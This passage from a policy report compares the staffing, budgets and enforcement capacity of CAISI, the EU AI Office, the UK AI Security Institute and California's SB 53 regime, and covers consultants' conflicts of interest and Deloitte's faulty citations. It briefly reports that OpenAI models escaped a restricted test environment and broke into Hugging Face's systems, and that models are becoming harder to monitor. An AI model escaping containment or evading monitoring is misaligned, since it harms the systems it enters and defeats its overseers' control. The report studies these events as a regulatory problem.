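| Pay | Up to $195,200 on the ordinary federal scale in Washington (2025), more for some senior specialists | About $55,000–120,000, lightly taxed (2025) | Above normal civil service rates (2025) |

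Only the AI Office can order a company to do anything, so it needs lawyers and investigators that the other two bodies can do without. It also has staff who work on innovation policy. It is therefore fairer to compare the roughly 40 people in its safety unit with the 90 technical staff in London. By that measure, the AI Office has fewer than half as many specialists as the London body, which depends on companies' cooperation.

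### CAISI's budget

CAISI is part of NIST and began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI in June 2025 and focused it more on national security and foreign AI. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Most published figures still use the name CAISI.

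The White House's AI Action Plan gave CAISI seventeen tasks, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. They include security research, tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and work on voluntary standards. Companies choose whether to let CAISI test their models before release.

Congress provided up to $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in fiscal 2026, out of at least $55 million for NIST's AI work, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill*. CAISI received the same amount in each of the previous two years. The often-quoted total of $15 million includes half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for improvements to federal technology. The loan covered only fiscal 2025 and 2026, so CAISI can't count on $15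 million in later years.

### The estimates of $26 million and $84 million

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants Congress to give CAISI more money, estimated the cost of the work in the Action Plan. It sorted the tasks into four groups and worked out how many people each group would need. It consulted members of leading AI evaluation organisations and compared its results with staffing at similar bodies, including the UK institute.

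IFP then priced each employee at about $350,000 a year. It started from $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington, and multiplied by 1.8 to cover the other costs of employing someone at NIST. The four groups of work come to $52 million:

| Work | Annual cost |
|---|---|
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million |
| Running evaluations and monitoring the field | $13.7 million |
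| Sharing findings and working with industry and international standards bodies | $10.2 million |
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million |

Support staff, overheads, contractors and computing raise the total to as much as $84 million. On IFP's assumptions, that would employ roughly 190 people. IFP's limited version would cost $26 million and employ about 60 people, who could write baseline standards and test new models for the most serious dangers but would have little time to work with industry or foreign governments.

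The two estimates differ because the larger one covers more of the Action Plan's work for CAISI. IFP acknowledges that the plan uses the word "should" and does not legally bind agencies. A legislator who wants only the core tests could therefore accept IFP's calculations and still reject the larger budget.

IFP assumes one pay rate for everyone, which it says overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior researchers. It also assumes that evaluations will last for many years before they need major updates, which seems optimistic because a test of ability becomes much less useful once every new model passes it.

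The UK institute's budget offers a rough check on the $84 million figure. ABC News puts CAISI's $10 million at about an eighth of the UK budget, which implies about $80 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* includes the loan in CAISI's funding and says the UK institute has almost six times as much, or just under $90 million. If the UK institute still has about 250 staff, its total spending is between $320,000 and $360,000 per person, compared with about $440,000 in IFP's model. Higher American salaries may explain much of the difference. Even so, $84 million is a plausible budget for an institute of about the UK's size.

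IFP also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to the work as the UK does. This argument is much weaker because, although a larger government has more agencies to advise, it doesn't have ten times as many frontier models to test.

### Funding for 2027

The White House's budget request for fiscal 2027 would bring CAISI close to IFP's limited version. IFP puts the request at $27 million, while NIST described an increase from $11 million to $28 million in a budget presentation. IFP says the administration prepared the request before the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which were much better than earlier models at carrying out cyberattacks on their own.

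Representative Jay Obernolte has sponsored a bill that would write CAISI into law and authorise $20 million a year. The House science committee approved it in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer reported that $20 million was the most House procedure allowed. Obernolte told a hearing in July that the centre would probably need close to $100 million. He had already withdrawn an amendment for that amount because he could not know exactly what CAISI would need, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

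Even if the bill passes, it only authorises spending, and Congress has to provide the money separately. Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* notes that temporary funding expires on 11 December 2026 and that negotiations over funding for the rest of the fiscal year continue.

More money would help with hiring, but CAISI could not match private salaries even with IFP's full budget. Technical workers at leading AI companies can earn more than $1 million a year. Paying 190 people $1 million each would cost $190 million before CAISI bought any computing. Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science adviser, told the July hearing that people with the skills to test models could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted CAISI to recruit them for limited-time "tours of duty". That might attract people who would not accept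 a government salary permanently, but CAISI would have to keep replacing them.

### Changes of director at CAISI

CAISI lost two directors in 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer writes that people attributed the decision partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. A Commerce Department official told Axios that the department had always meant his appointment to be temporary.

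NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then took over as acting director while also running the rest of NIST. The Commerce Department expected to announce a permanent director within weeks, but ABC News reported on 8 November that there was still no permanent director.

The centre has kept some highly regarded specialists, including Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning models at OpenAI and was the centre's head of AI safety in mid-2026. But Burns's removal may discourage other researchers from leaving companies for government posts, especially those who have worked for a company the administration dislikes. Higher pay would not eliminate the risk of being removed. Transformer argues that writing CAISI into law would make it more stable and might help it recruit.

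### Staff at the EU AI Office

The AI Office opened in 2024 and has well over 100 responsibilities. According to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, it had more than 125 staff in autumn 2025 and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, which would have brought the total to about 160. In spring 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff.

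She added that more than 40 people worked in the safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). In late July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people. Some people may have left in the meantime, or the two figures may count staff differently.

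A second unit, for regulation and compliance, shares the enforcement work. When the office's new powers began in August, the two units had 71 people, about half of the office's staff, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The Commission had advertised for more staff, but it expected the roughly 40 extra positions to become available only during 2027. These would bring the two units to about 111 people. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had argued in December 2024 that the units needed at least 200.

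### Why the AI Office hires slowly

Job postings in 2025 offered between $55,000 and $120,000, and EU staff pay little tax. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that these would be good salaries in almost any other sector. A $1 million package at an AI company is more than eight times the highest salary in those postings. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, said the Commission's rigid pay scales leave little room to offer more.

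Candidates must also be EU citizens, which rules out most American, British, Indian and Chinese specialists. Officials face pressure to spread jobs among the 27 nationalities, although Baneth doubted that any formal rule requires it. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, said the pool of European AI specialists is very small. Many of them move to the United States for higher pay or prefer European cities with more AI companies than Brussels.

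Recruitment takes several months, and some applicants accept other jobs while they wait. Senior posts have taken longer to fill. Applications for the post of lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the European Commission announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, more than a year and a half later, in summer 2026. For much of that time, the office was preparing to supervise frontier developers and had no lead scientific adviser.

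Despite these obstacles, the safety unit has attracted specialists from well-known employers. Jan Brauner came from Oxford and the research organisation RAND, Simon Möller from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK AI Security Institute. At least two people moved from the AI Office to the UK institute in 2025. Moves between public bodies do not increase the total number of specialists in government.

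A scientific panel of 60 independent specialists adds some capacity by advising the AI Office and national authorities, and the EU's cybersecurity agency helps with cyber risks. But neither can take over the office's legal responsibility for deciding whether a company has complied.

### How the AI Office has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Companies whose models pose systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties, Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, who represents model providers, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative.

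In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. It wanted to know how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what each company had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, as summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

Requesting information from a company is easier for the office than evaluating a model, because officials don't have to design a test or run the model themselves. The company does most of the work and chooses how to explain its results, so officials still need technical knowledge to notice when it avoids a question.

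In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged the European Council, where the EU's national leaders meet, to ensure full enforcement. They want the Commission to follow its requests for information with model evaluations and, where necessary, fines or removal from the market. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, so they want the EU to be able to check, for example, claims about computing power and test results. Such checks would require engineers with access to the company's records, and probably more of them than the office has.

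Some obstacles to enforcement are purely legal, so more staff would not remove them. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the *New York Times* found enforcement was difficult partly because the EU AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release.

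### How the UK institute hired faster

The UK AI Security Institute launched in 2023 and had about 250 staff in August 2025. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, told Transformer that the government had deliberately freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy. It pays more than the civil service typically does and can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. Its early recruits included Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI, who is now also the prime minister's AI adviser.

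It also began with more money. Its £100 million at launch was more than twice the AI Office's €46.5 million, according to figures from the Center for Future Generations, a think tank. The two sums may cover different periods, so the ratio is approximate.

The work itself may also matter. The institute has no AI law to enforce, and its researchers can spend their time on experiments. Risto Uuk, who follows EU policy for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, suggested to Transformer that many of the researchers work only on advanced models, outside any regulatory system. An AI Office employee with the same skills may have to help write formal requests and decisions that could end up in court. Some researchers would choose London for that reason even if both employers paid the same.

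The two bodies differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot show which difference mattered most. Dropping the EU's nationality rule, for instance, would widen the pool of candidates but would not speed up hiring.

The UK institute's size seems to have helped it find weaknesses in AI models. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published documents for several 2026 models list weaknesses that it found and none found by CAISI, although CAISI may have reported its findings privately. But the UK institute has no power to make a developer provide a model or fix a weakness.

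### National authorities in the EU

National authorities, rather than the AI Office, supervise most AI products under the AI Act. If a European welfare office bought fraud-scoring software from an ordinary vendor, a national authority would check whether the software complied with the Act. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate these authorities and set penalties.

Cullen International (2026) surveyed 19 of the 27 EU member states in April 2026. Only Denmark, Finland and Italy had national AI laws in place, and another nine had proposals. The survey did not cover the other eight member states, so the EU total may have been higher, and some governments may have acted since.

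A designated authority still needs money and staff, and it is less clear how many governments have provided either. The Commission said in August that enforcement would depend on member states giving the authorities adequate resources. Most of the surveyed countries that had chosen or proposed authorities planned to divide the work among several. Nine, including Germany, Ireland and the Netherlands, gave enforcement powers to their telecoms regulators.

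A telecoms regulator already has engineers and experience of supervising large companies. It is less likely to have anyone who knows how a welfare office closes a claim, or how a biased sample of past investigations can distort an error rate. If the work is divided among existing regulators, people who know the field do more of it, but each regulator then needs its own AI specialist or has to borrow one.

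Governments have more time to hire because most high-risk rules have been postponed until December 2027. But they still need staff now, because the bans on certain AI practices and the new transparency rules already apply, and national authorities enforce them for most products.

### California's "trust but verify" law

California has tried to reduce the expertise its government needs at the start. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. The act's "trust but verify" approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which proposed principles for regulating frontier AI while its risks remained uncertain.

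California relies on frontier developers to design their own safety practices because they have much of the relevant expertise. Large developers must publish a frontier safety framework and review it every year. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer must publish a report on it. According to FPF's *California’s SB 53*, the report includes the results of risk assessments and the part outside evaluators played in them. Developers can remove trade secrets and security details from the frameworks they publish.

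Verification under California's AI safety law depends on two state offices, the Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general's office. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* explains that developers must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat. Large developers must also send that office confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The attorney general can seek civil penalties. A third office, the Department of Technology, can recommend changes to which companies the law covers.

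The Office of Emergency Services is better known for handling earthquakes and wildfires. If a developer reports in a summary that an unreleased model is unlikely to escape human control inside the company, an official has to know whether the tests described there support that conclusion or merely failed to find a problem. Outside researchers can't help, because *SB 53* exempts the reports from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish anonymised summaries of incidents, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*.

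The attorney general's lawyers may have to decide whether a company kept the promises in its own framework. If the company promised to run a named test before every release, a lawyer can ask for the test record, but would also need an engineer to judge whether the company kept a promise of "adequate safeguards".

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, objects that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance. ARI expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. These can reveal serious violations, as journalists and insiders have done in other industries, but they are less likely to reveal a weak test that everyone at the company believes is sound.

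Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, take a more favourable view of SB 53. They call it a critical first step that will produce evidence for later policy, and note that it has inspired similar measures in New York and Illinois. But they conclude that California must strengthen its ability to evaluate models and make sure companies report enough about serious incidents.

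The state still has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be and which incident reports officials should examine first, and both decisions take skilled people. One of the report's authors has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, and another has joined Anthropic.

### What a headcount shows

According to the earlier cost estimates, limited audits of ten frontier developers twice a year would take the equivalent of 20 to 40 full-time staff. The AI Office's safety unit is about that size, so these audits could take between half and all of its time, leaving little for guidance, incident reports and smaller developers.

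Headcount is a poor measure of whether staff have the right skills. A cybersecurity specialist may be well prepared to examine a model that breaks into computer systems, but less able to judge an experiment on biological weapons. Ten experienced evaluators may also be more useful than 40 people who have never tested a frontier model. Turnover can also go unnoticed, because a body that replaces five senior researchers with five graduates reports the same headcount.

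A larger staff also does not guarantee influence. CAISI tested Anthropic's most advanced models in 2026, but according to Transformer, its evaluations had little effect on the government's decision to restrict the models.

Several of the figures come from people who argue for larger budgets. IFP wants more money for CAISI, and some of the evaluation organisations it consulted might win contracts if CAISI expanded. Obernolte sponsors CAISI's funding bill, and OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has also asked policymakers to increase the centre's funding. Transformer's publisher receives donations from the Future of Life Institute, which wants the AI Office to hire faster. These interests affect estimates of what a body needs, such as the $84 million that depends on IFP's judgement, more than public records of what it has, such as Congress's $10 million. Virkkunen had the opposite incentive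 when she was asked whether the EU could enforce its rules, since a higher staff number made the Commission look better prepared.

Evidence that more staff would lead to better enforcement is less direct. The *New York Times* reported, after more than 20 interviews, that limited staff and money had hampered enforcement of the AI Act. The people interviewed may be right, but officials in almost any agency would say they need more staff. The Comptroller's review of New York City's hiring-law checks shows that careful work can matter, but it doesn't show how many people an agency needs.

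Data protection authorities in the EU would allow a larger comparison, because they all enforce the same privacy regulation but have very different budgets. A researcher could compare how quickly they investigate complaints and how often courts uphold their decisions. Counting fines per employee would be misleading, because many of the largest technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland and are supervised there. Following one authority before and after it hired technical staff would be more informative, provided its legal powers and the companies it supervised stayed the same.

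## Consultants who draft, explain and assure the rules

A public body that cannot hire enough specialists can buy their time from a consultancy. Ireland's enterprise department did this in October 2025, when it hired the accounting firm KPMG to write a plan for the authority that will coordinate the country's enforcement of the AI Act. The contract was worth €60,000, according to the Publications Office of the EU's *Provision of Consultancy on Implementation plan* (2025). That would buy about three months of one specialist's time at $300,000 a year, the staff cost assumed earlier for auditors.

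### Drafting, advising and certifying

Consultants can help a public body write a rule, advise a company or agency on what the rule means, or certify that someone has met it. These jobs require much the same knowledge, so a firm that does one well has good reason to sell the others.

A firm that helps draft rules and also advises clients on them learns about the rules before its competitors do. In Australia, a PwC tax partner confidentially advised the Treasury on new laws against tax avoidance by multinationals. He shared what he learned with colleagues, who used it to win business from the companies the laws targeted. After the case became public in 2023, PwC sold its Australian government consulting business for one dollar. A firm can also profit without leaking anything, because vague or complicated wording brings in more clients who need it explained.

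Advising and certifying the same client causes a different problem, a conflict of interest. Suppose a consultancy tells the welfare office's software vendor that its records are good enough for an audit, and the vendor later hires the same consultancy to do the audit. To report that the records are inadequate, the consultancy would have to admit that its advice was wrong and risk losing a client that pays for both services. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work for the company. Congress responded in 2002 by barring accounting firms from selling many kinds of consulting to companies whose accounts they audit. The EU's AI Act likewise forbids notified bodies to do consultancy that conflicts with their independence, but companies also buy a lot of AI assurance from other providers, which the rule doesn't cover.

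A firm that both drafts and certifies can favour criteria that suit its own testing methods, or approve a text its own staff helped write. There was a similar risk when the Commission used Ernst & Young to assess earlier standards.

Disclosure helps others decide how far to trust a certifier. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that the third draft of the EU's Code of Practice seemed to require checks for conflicts of interest among outside evaluators. The draft did not explicitly require companies to describe those checks in their reports to the AI Office.

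Strictly separating the three kinds of work also has a drawback. Someone who helped write a rule knows its purpose, which readers often need to know when the wording doesn't settle a case. If that person may never advise anyone, others have to work out the purpose from the text.

### Wavestone, Intellera and CEPS

The EU hired outside consultants to help produce its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *EU AI Office delegates codes of practice for AI models* that they would manage the drafting process. The AI Office was only a few months old at the time. The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) allowed nine months for the whole job. More than 1,000 people and organisations asked to take part.

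The Commission hired a consortium under an existing framework contract. Its members were two consultancies, Wavestone from France and Intellera from Italy, and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German campaign group LobbyControl, describes their tasks based on interviews with insiders. The contractors dealt with participants, handled external communications and prepared meetings by collecting questions and comments. They also reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. Wavestone would not tell the investigators which tasks the consortium had, and Intellera and CEPS did not reply.

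Most of this is administration, but summarising comments takes judgement. Suppose 40 organisations object to a definition for six different reasons. A summary might present this as one widespread objection or as six minor ones, and that choice might change how the drafters respond.

The format of the meetings made written comments more important. Participants had to submit questions in advance through an online platform, where others could vote for them, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. Participants could not unmute themselves or write comments during the meeting. Some of the investigation's sources said officials sometimes avoided controversial questions even when those questions had enough votes.

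### Who controlled the Code's wording

Thirteen independent experts wrote the drafts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. The AI Office appointed them, as the European Commission explains in its account of the process. According to the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the criteria for independence included having no financial interest in the outcome. The chairs decided which comments to accept and how to word each commitment.

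The chairs did not control the timetable or the list of participants. The AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, had to assess whether the finished Code was adequate. If it was not, the Commission could write common rules itself. But officials could not rewrite individual sentences. When a member of the European Parliament complained about possible discrepancies between the Code and the Act, the Commission said it could judge the Code only as a whole and could not amend it (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*). The chairs therefore had more control over the text than outside advisers usually have.

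They could also learn participants' views without the consultants. They heard from AI companies directly in workshops and could read the original comments. The European Commission counted 354 written submissions on the first draft. That is about 27 for each of the thirteen people, a manageable number in the month or so before the second draft appeared. There is no public record of how many they read in full or how often they relied on a summary.

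Corporate Europe Observatory identifies several changes between the second and third drafts that weakened the Code. The second draft required companies to assess large-scale illegal discrimination as a systemic risk. Google and Microsoft asked in identical wording for this to become optional, and the third draft moved it to a list of risks for "potential consideration". In the copyright chapter, the third draft replaced a requirement to check the copyright status of datasets obtained from others with a requirement to make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information.

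The investigation attributes these changes to lobbying by the companies and does not trace any of them to Wavestone, Intellera or CEPS. There are also good explanations that don't involve the consultants. Meta and Google had suggested they might not sign the Code, and the United States government was also pressing the Commission. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, wrote that the Commission gave a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of drafting. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) mentions the same concern and notes that the AI Act itself gives model providers the leading role in drafting the Code and other groups a supporting role.

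A researcher could test the consultants' influence by comparing the original comments with the summaries and then with the next draft. If the summaries regularly left out objections from one side, the contractors would need to explain why. Mateus Carvalho, who is studying the process, asked the Commission in December 2025 for documents on Intellera's and Wavestone's tasks. According to his correspondence on AsktheEU, a website for requests to EU institutions, the Commission identified about eight such documents, including the contract, progress reports and a final report. It also held roughly 1,000 feedback forms on the three drafts. The Commission initially asked him to limit his request to 15 documents, which would be far too few for such a comparison.

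### The complaint about commercial ties

An earlier news report had said that Wavestone advised companies on complying with the AI Act but had no providers of general-purpose models among its clients. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl found that all three contractors had ties to such providers:

| Contractor | Ties to providers of general-purpose models |
|---|---|
| Wavestone | Microsoft selected it in 2023 to help French companies adopt its AI assistant, Copilot, and gave it a partner award in late 2024, when it was already working on the Code. It also worked with Google's and Amazon's cloud businesses. |
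| Intellera | Accenture bought it in April 2024. Accenture describes itself as a key partner of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other technology companies. |
| CEPS | Its corporate members included Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Membership cost €15,000–30,000 a year and gave companies access to task forces and a say in research priorities. |

The two groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman in June 2025. Kroet reports in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that they argued Wavestone and Intellera had a direct commercial interest in rules on general-purpose AI. The Commission's tender had excluded bidders whose conflicting interests might harm their work, so the groups thought the Commission should have rejected the consortium.

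Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the investigators consulted, was more cautious. He said the Commission has wide discretion in hiring consultants, and that a tie to a company isn't automatically a conflict of interest. But he thought these ties could be politically problematic, and he wanted to know whether the contractors had declared them and whether the Commission had checked.

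It is also unclear which outcome the consultancies would have preferred. A firm that installs Microsoft's products may want to protect Microsoft from strict rules. But a firm that sells advice on the AI Act may earn more if the rules are strict, because companies will need more help complying. Both interests give the Commission a reason to watch such a firm closely, but neither shows that the firm tried to weaken the Code.

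Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier responded publicly that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to engage through the same channels, according to Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own description of workshops reserved for model providers, and it does not address the contractors' ties. The two groups said the Commission had not answered their follow-up questions by the time they complained, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025).

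The outcome of the complaint is unclear, and no decision on it has come to light. The key-topics chapter of the European Ombudsman's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes a separate inquiry into the AI standards process but does not discuss the Code's consultants. However, the chapter covers only a small selection of cases, and the Ombudsman's office opened 492 inquiries that year.

The Ombudsman and the Commission took such ties seriously in earlier cases. The Commission once hired a division of the investment company BlackRock to study how banking rules should treat environmental and social risks. The Ombudsman concluded that the Commission had not adequately considered the conflict of interest, Keating reports in *EU watchdog slams Commission for appointing BlackRock as ESG finance advisor*. In 2023 the Commission ended a consultancy's contract for a study of merger policy because people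 might see the result as biased, according to the European Ombudsman. EU procurement law now excludes bidders with professional conflicts of interest, as the European Ombudsman's *Ethics standards in the EU administration* notes.

BlackRock and the merger consultancy were hired to produce policy studies, whereas the Code's contractors supported experts who made the decisions. If the contractors' work was only administrative, this difference is a fair reason to judge their ties less strictly. The contract and progress reports would help to show whether it was.

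### Deloitte's report on welfare penalties

Australia's employment department had trouble checking a consultant's work. The department runs the Targeted Compliance Framework, a partly automated system that can suspend or cut the payments of unemployed people who miss appointments or fail to meet other obligations. In December 2024 the department hired Deloitte to examine whether the system was working as intended. Deloitte had to compare the software's code with the law and the department's policy, which took both programmers and people who understood welfare law.

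Deloitte's final report was dated 4 July 2025. Seven weeks later, a journalist at the *Australian Financial Review* emailed the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) about references that seemed to be false. Chris Rudge, a welfare academic at the University of Sydney, had found the errors, according to Accounting Times. The email, which DEWR (2025) released, lists two books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed. The report had cited one of them on five pages. The report had also cited a real article under the wrong title to support a recommendation about software design, although the article was about the conditions attached to welfare payments.

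Deloitte explained what had happened in a letter of 2 September, which the Department of Finance (2025) later released. The employment department had considered a proposal from Deloitte and agreed to let the firm use a ChatGPT-based tool to analyse the code. Deloitte's staff had then also used generative AI to complete and format the citations and to shorten a summary of a court case about an automated welfare debt. They reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

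Deloitte said in its letter that it had told the employment department what caused the errors, but the department replied that nobody at Deloitte had told it AI was responsible. The department asked for the final instalment of A$97,587.11 back, because that payment had depended on a report of professional quality. CFO Dive reports that Deloitte refunded the money, about 22 per cent of a contract originally worth some A$440,000. In October Deloitte (2025) apologised and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

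Deloitte maintained that its findings and recommendations were unaffected, citing what it called an independent review. Its own chief risk officer had directed that review, so in effect the firm certified its own advice. The findings may well be correct, since a false footnote doesn't prove that someone misread the code. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published the corrected version and said in the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review Final Report* (2025) that it fixed a small number of references and footnotes. Deloitte's letter shows that the firm had also revised the court case summary, which contained errors.

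Checking whether a book exists takes a few minutes and no knowledge of AI. The department could have found these errors by asking a librarian or someone who knew the field to check the report. The errors are therefore weak evidence of a shortage of specialists, and better evidence that the department accepted the report without basic checks. Checking the main findings would have been much harder, because an official would have had to read the code, know the law and repeat part of the analysis, which is the work the department had hired Deloitte to do. If Deloitte had misread the code but cited only real books, Rudge would probably not have noticed.

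The department had some expertise and bargaining power. It had assessed Deloitte's proposal to use AI on the code before agreeing to it, and the payment terms gave it grounds to demand a refund. It used those terms only after an outsider found the problem, which he could do because the department had published the report. Governments keep a lot of consultants' work confidential, so similar errors elsewhere might never come to light, and we can't tell from one report how common they are.

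### Whether consultants build or erode public capacity

In *The Big Con* (2023), the economists Mariana Mazzucato and Rosie Collington argue that governments lose ability when they rely on consultants. Officials learn by doing a job, including by making mistakes. If a consultancy does the job instead, its staff gain the experience and take it with them when the contract ends. The government is then less able to do similar work, write a sensible contract for it or notice poor advice, so it hires consultants again. Mazzucato and Collington also argue that consultancies bear too little of the risk that their advice will fail and too often work for clients with opposing interests.

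Their evidence consists largely of case histories, which can show how a government loses knowledge but not how often it does. Lost knowledge may also lead to the use of consultants, because a government that has already cut its staff will have to hire more consultants and will have fewer people to supervise them.

Ian Kirkpatrick, Andrew Sturdy and colleagues (2019) tested more systematically whether consultants help, by following 120 National Health Service hospital trusts in England from 2009/10 to 2012/13. The trusts spent an average of about £1.2 million a year each on management consultants, and those that spent more tended to become less efficient. The average loss was small, at about £10,600 a year for each trust, but it came on top of the fees.

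The result is an average, so some trusts may have benefited. A trust may also hire consultants because it expects trouble, and its efficiency would then fall whatever the consultants did. Following the same trusts over several years reduces this problem but cannot eliminate it. The study measured efficiency rather than the ability of a hospital's own staff to do the work. In a 2022 follow-up, the same group found that using consultants tended to increase a trust's later demand for them. That finding fits *The Big Con* better, although a trust might also return to consultants because it was happy with their work.

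Neither study concerned AI, and testing a fraud model is very different work from reorganising a hospital. But hospital managers know how a hospital works, so they are better placed to supervise their consultants than an agency with no AI specialists is.

Defenders of consultants reply that consultants carry knowledge from one client to another. Someone who has tested fraud software for ten agencies will recognise a problem that an official meets only once. The American cities described earlier could have used such a person, since several could not tell whether a vendor's accuracy figure was good. Cities can also share knowledge directly, as they do through the GovAI Coalition, but their employees have to do so alongside their normal work. Confidentiality terms, however, may prevent consultants from telling one client what went wrong at another.

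Consultants can also cover a short period of heavy work. The AI Office needed people to organise hundreds of participants for less than a year. If it had hired permanent staff, it would have had to find them other work once the Code was finished. This argument does not apply to legal drafting and supervision, which continue for as long as the Act is in force.

The AI Office has since issued a €9.08 million tender for more technical work on systemic risks, including biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter. Contractors would run workshops on how each kind of harm might happen, build evaluation tools and monitor the risks. They would also write a reference procedure and a reporting template for risk assessment.

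For the same money, the AI Office could fund roughly 90 person-years of work at its highest advertised salary of 2025, before overheads and computing costs. But it cannot create posts that quickly, and it may not find 90 suitable people at that salary. A contract gives it access to specialists who would not move to Brussels or who are not EU citizens.

The procedure and template would also be interpretations of the law. If a template requires a model's score on one test but not the test conditions, companies may leave out information that would show the score to be misleading. An official who had worked on the template with the contractor would know why each question was there and could change it when models improved, while one who only received the finished document might have to hire the contractor again. The tender could therefore build the office's capacity or make it more dependent on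 contractors, depending largely on whether its own engineers have time to take part.

### The market for AI assurance

Consultancies and accounting firms also sell certification to private companies. In 2024 the British government estimated that 524 firms in the United Kingdom supplied AI assurance products or services and employed about 12,600 people to do so. Only 84 of the firms specialised in AI assurance. The government's broad definition included software tools and advice as well as independent checks, so the figure does not show how many people could audit a frontier developer.

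The large accounting firms entered this market more visibly in 2025. The *Financial Times* reported in June that they were competing to develop audits of AI products, and PwC began selling a service called Assurance for AI. The firms do not publish separate revenue for this work, so it is unclear whether this is already a substantial business or mainly a marketing plan.

Large accounting firms have some advantages over small evaluators: thousands of trained auditors, procedures for checking one another's work, and rules on independence. An international standard, ISAE 3000, already sets out how accountants should give assurance on matters other than financial accounts. A company that wants an opinion on its complaints process or its records of human review could reasonably hire one of these firms.

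ISAE 3000 requires suitable criteria, however, and doesn't supply any for AI. An accounting firm asked whether a model's safeguards are "adequate" would have to find criteria elsewhere or help the client write them, and helping would again make it both adviser and certifier. The firm would also need people who can test whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Few accountants can do that, so it would have to recruit from the same small group of specialists as the AI Office, the independent evaluators and the developers.

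## When AI companies supply the interpreters

The AI Office's safety unit has about 40 people, while a single frontier developer can employ thousands. When an official has to decide what "adequate safeguards" means for a new model, the people who know most about the model usually work, or used to work, for the company that built it. An official with little technical knowledge will struggle to tell whether their answer is the best available or just the one that suits the company.

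### Influence, reliance and capture

Regulatory capture is the steering of rules or their enforcement away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry. In the classic account, published by the economist George Stigler in 1971, established companies seek strict rules because new competitors can't afford to meet them. Later scholars added cases in which companies obtain weak rules or none.

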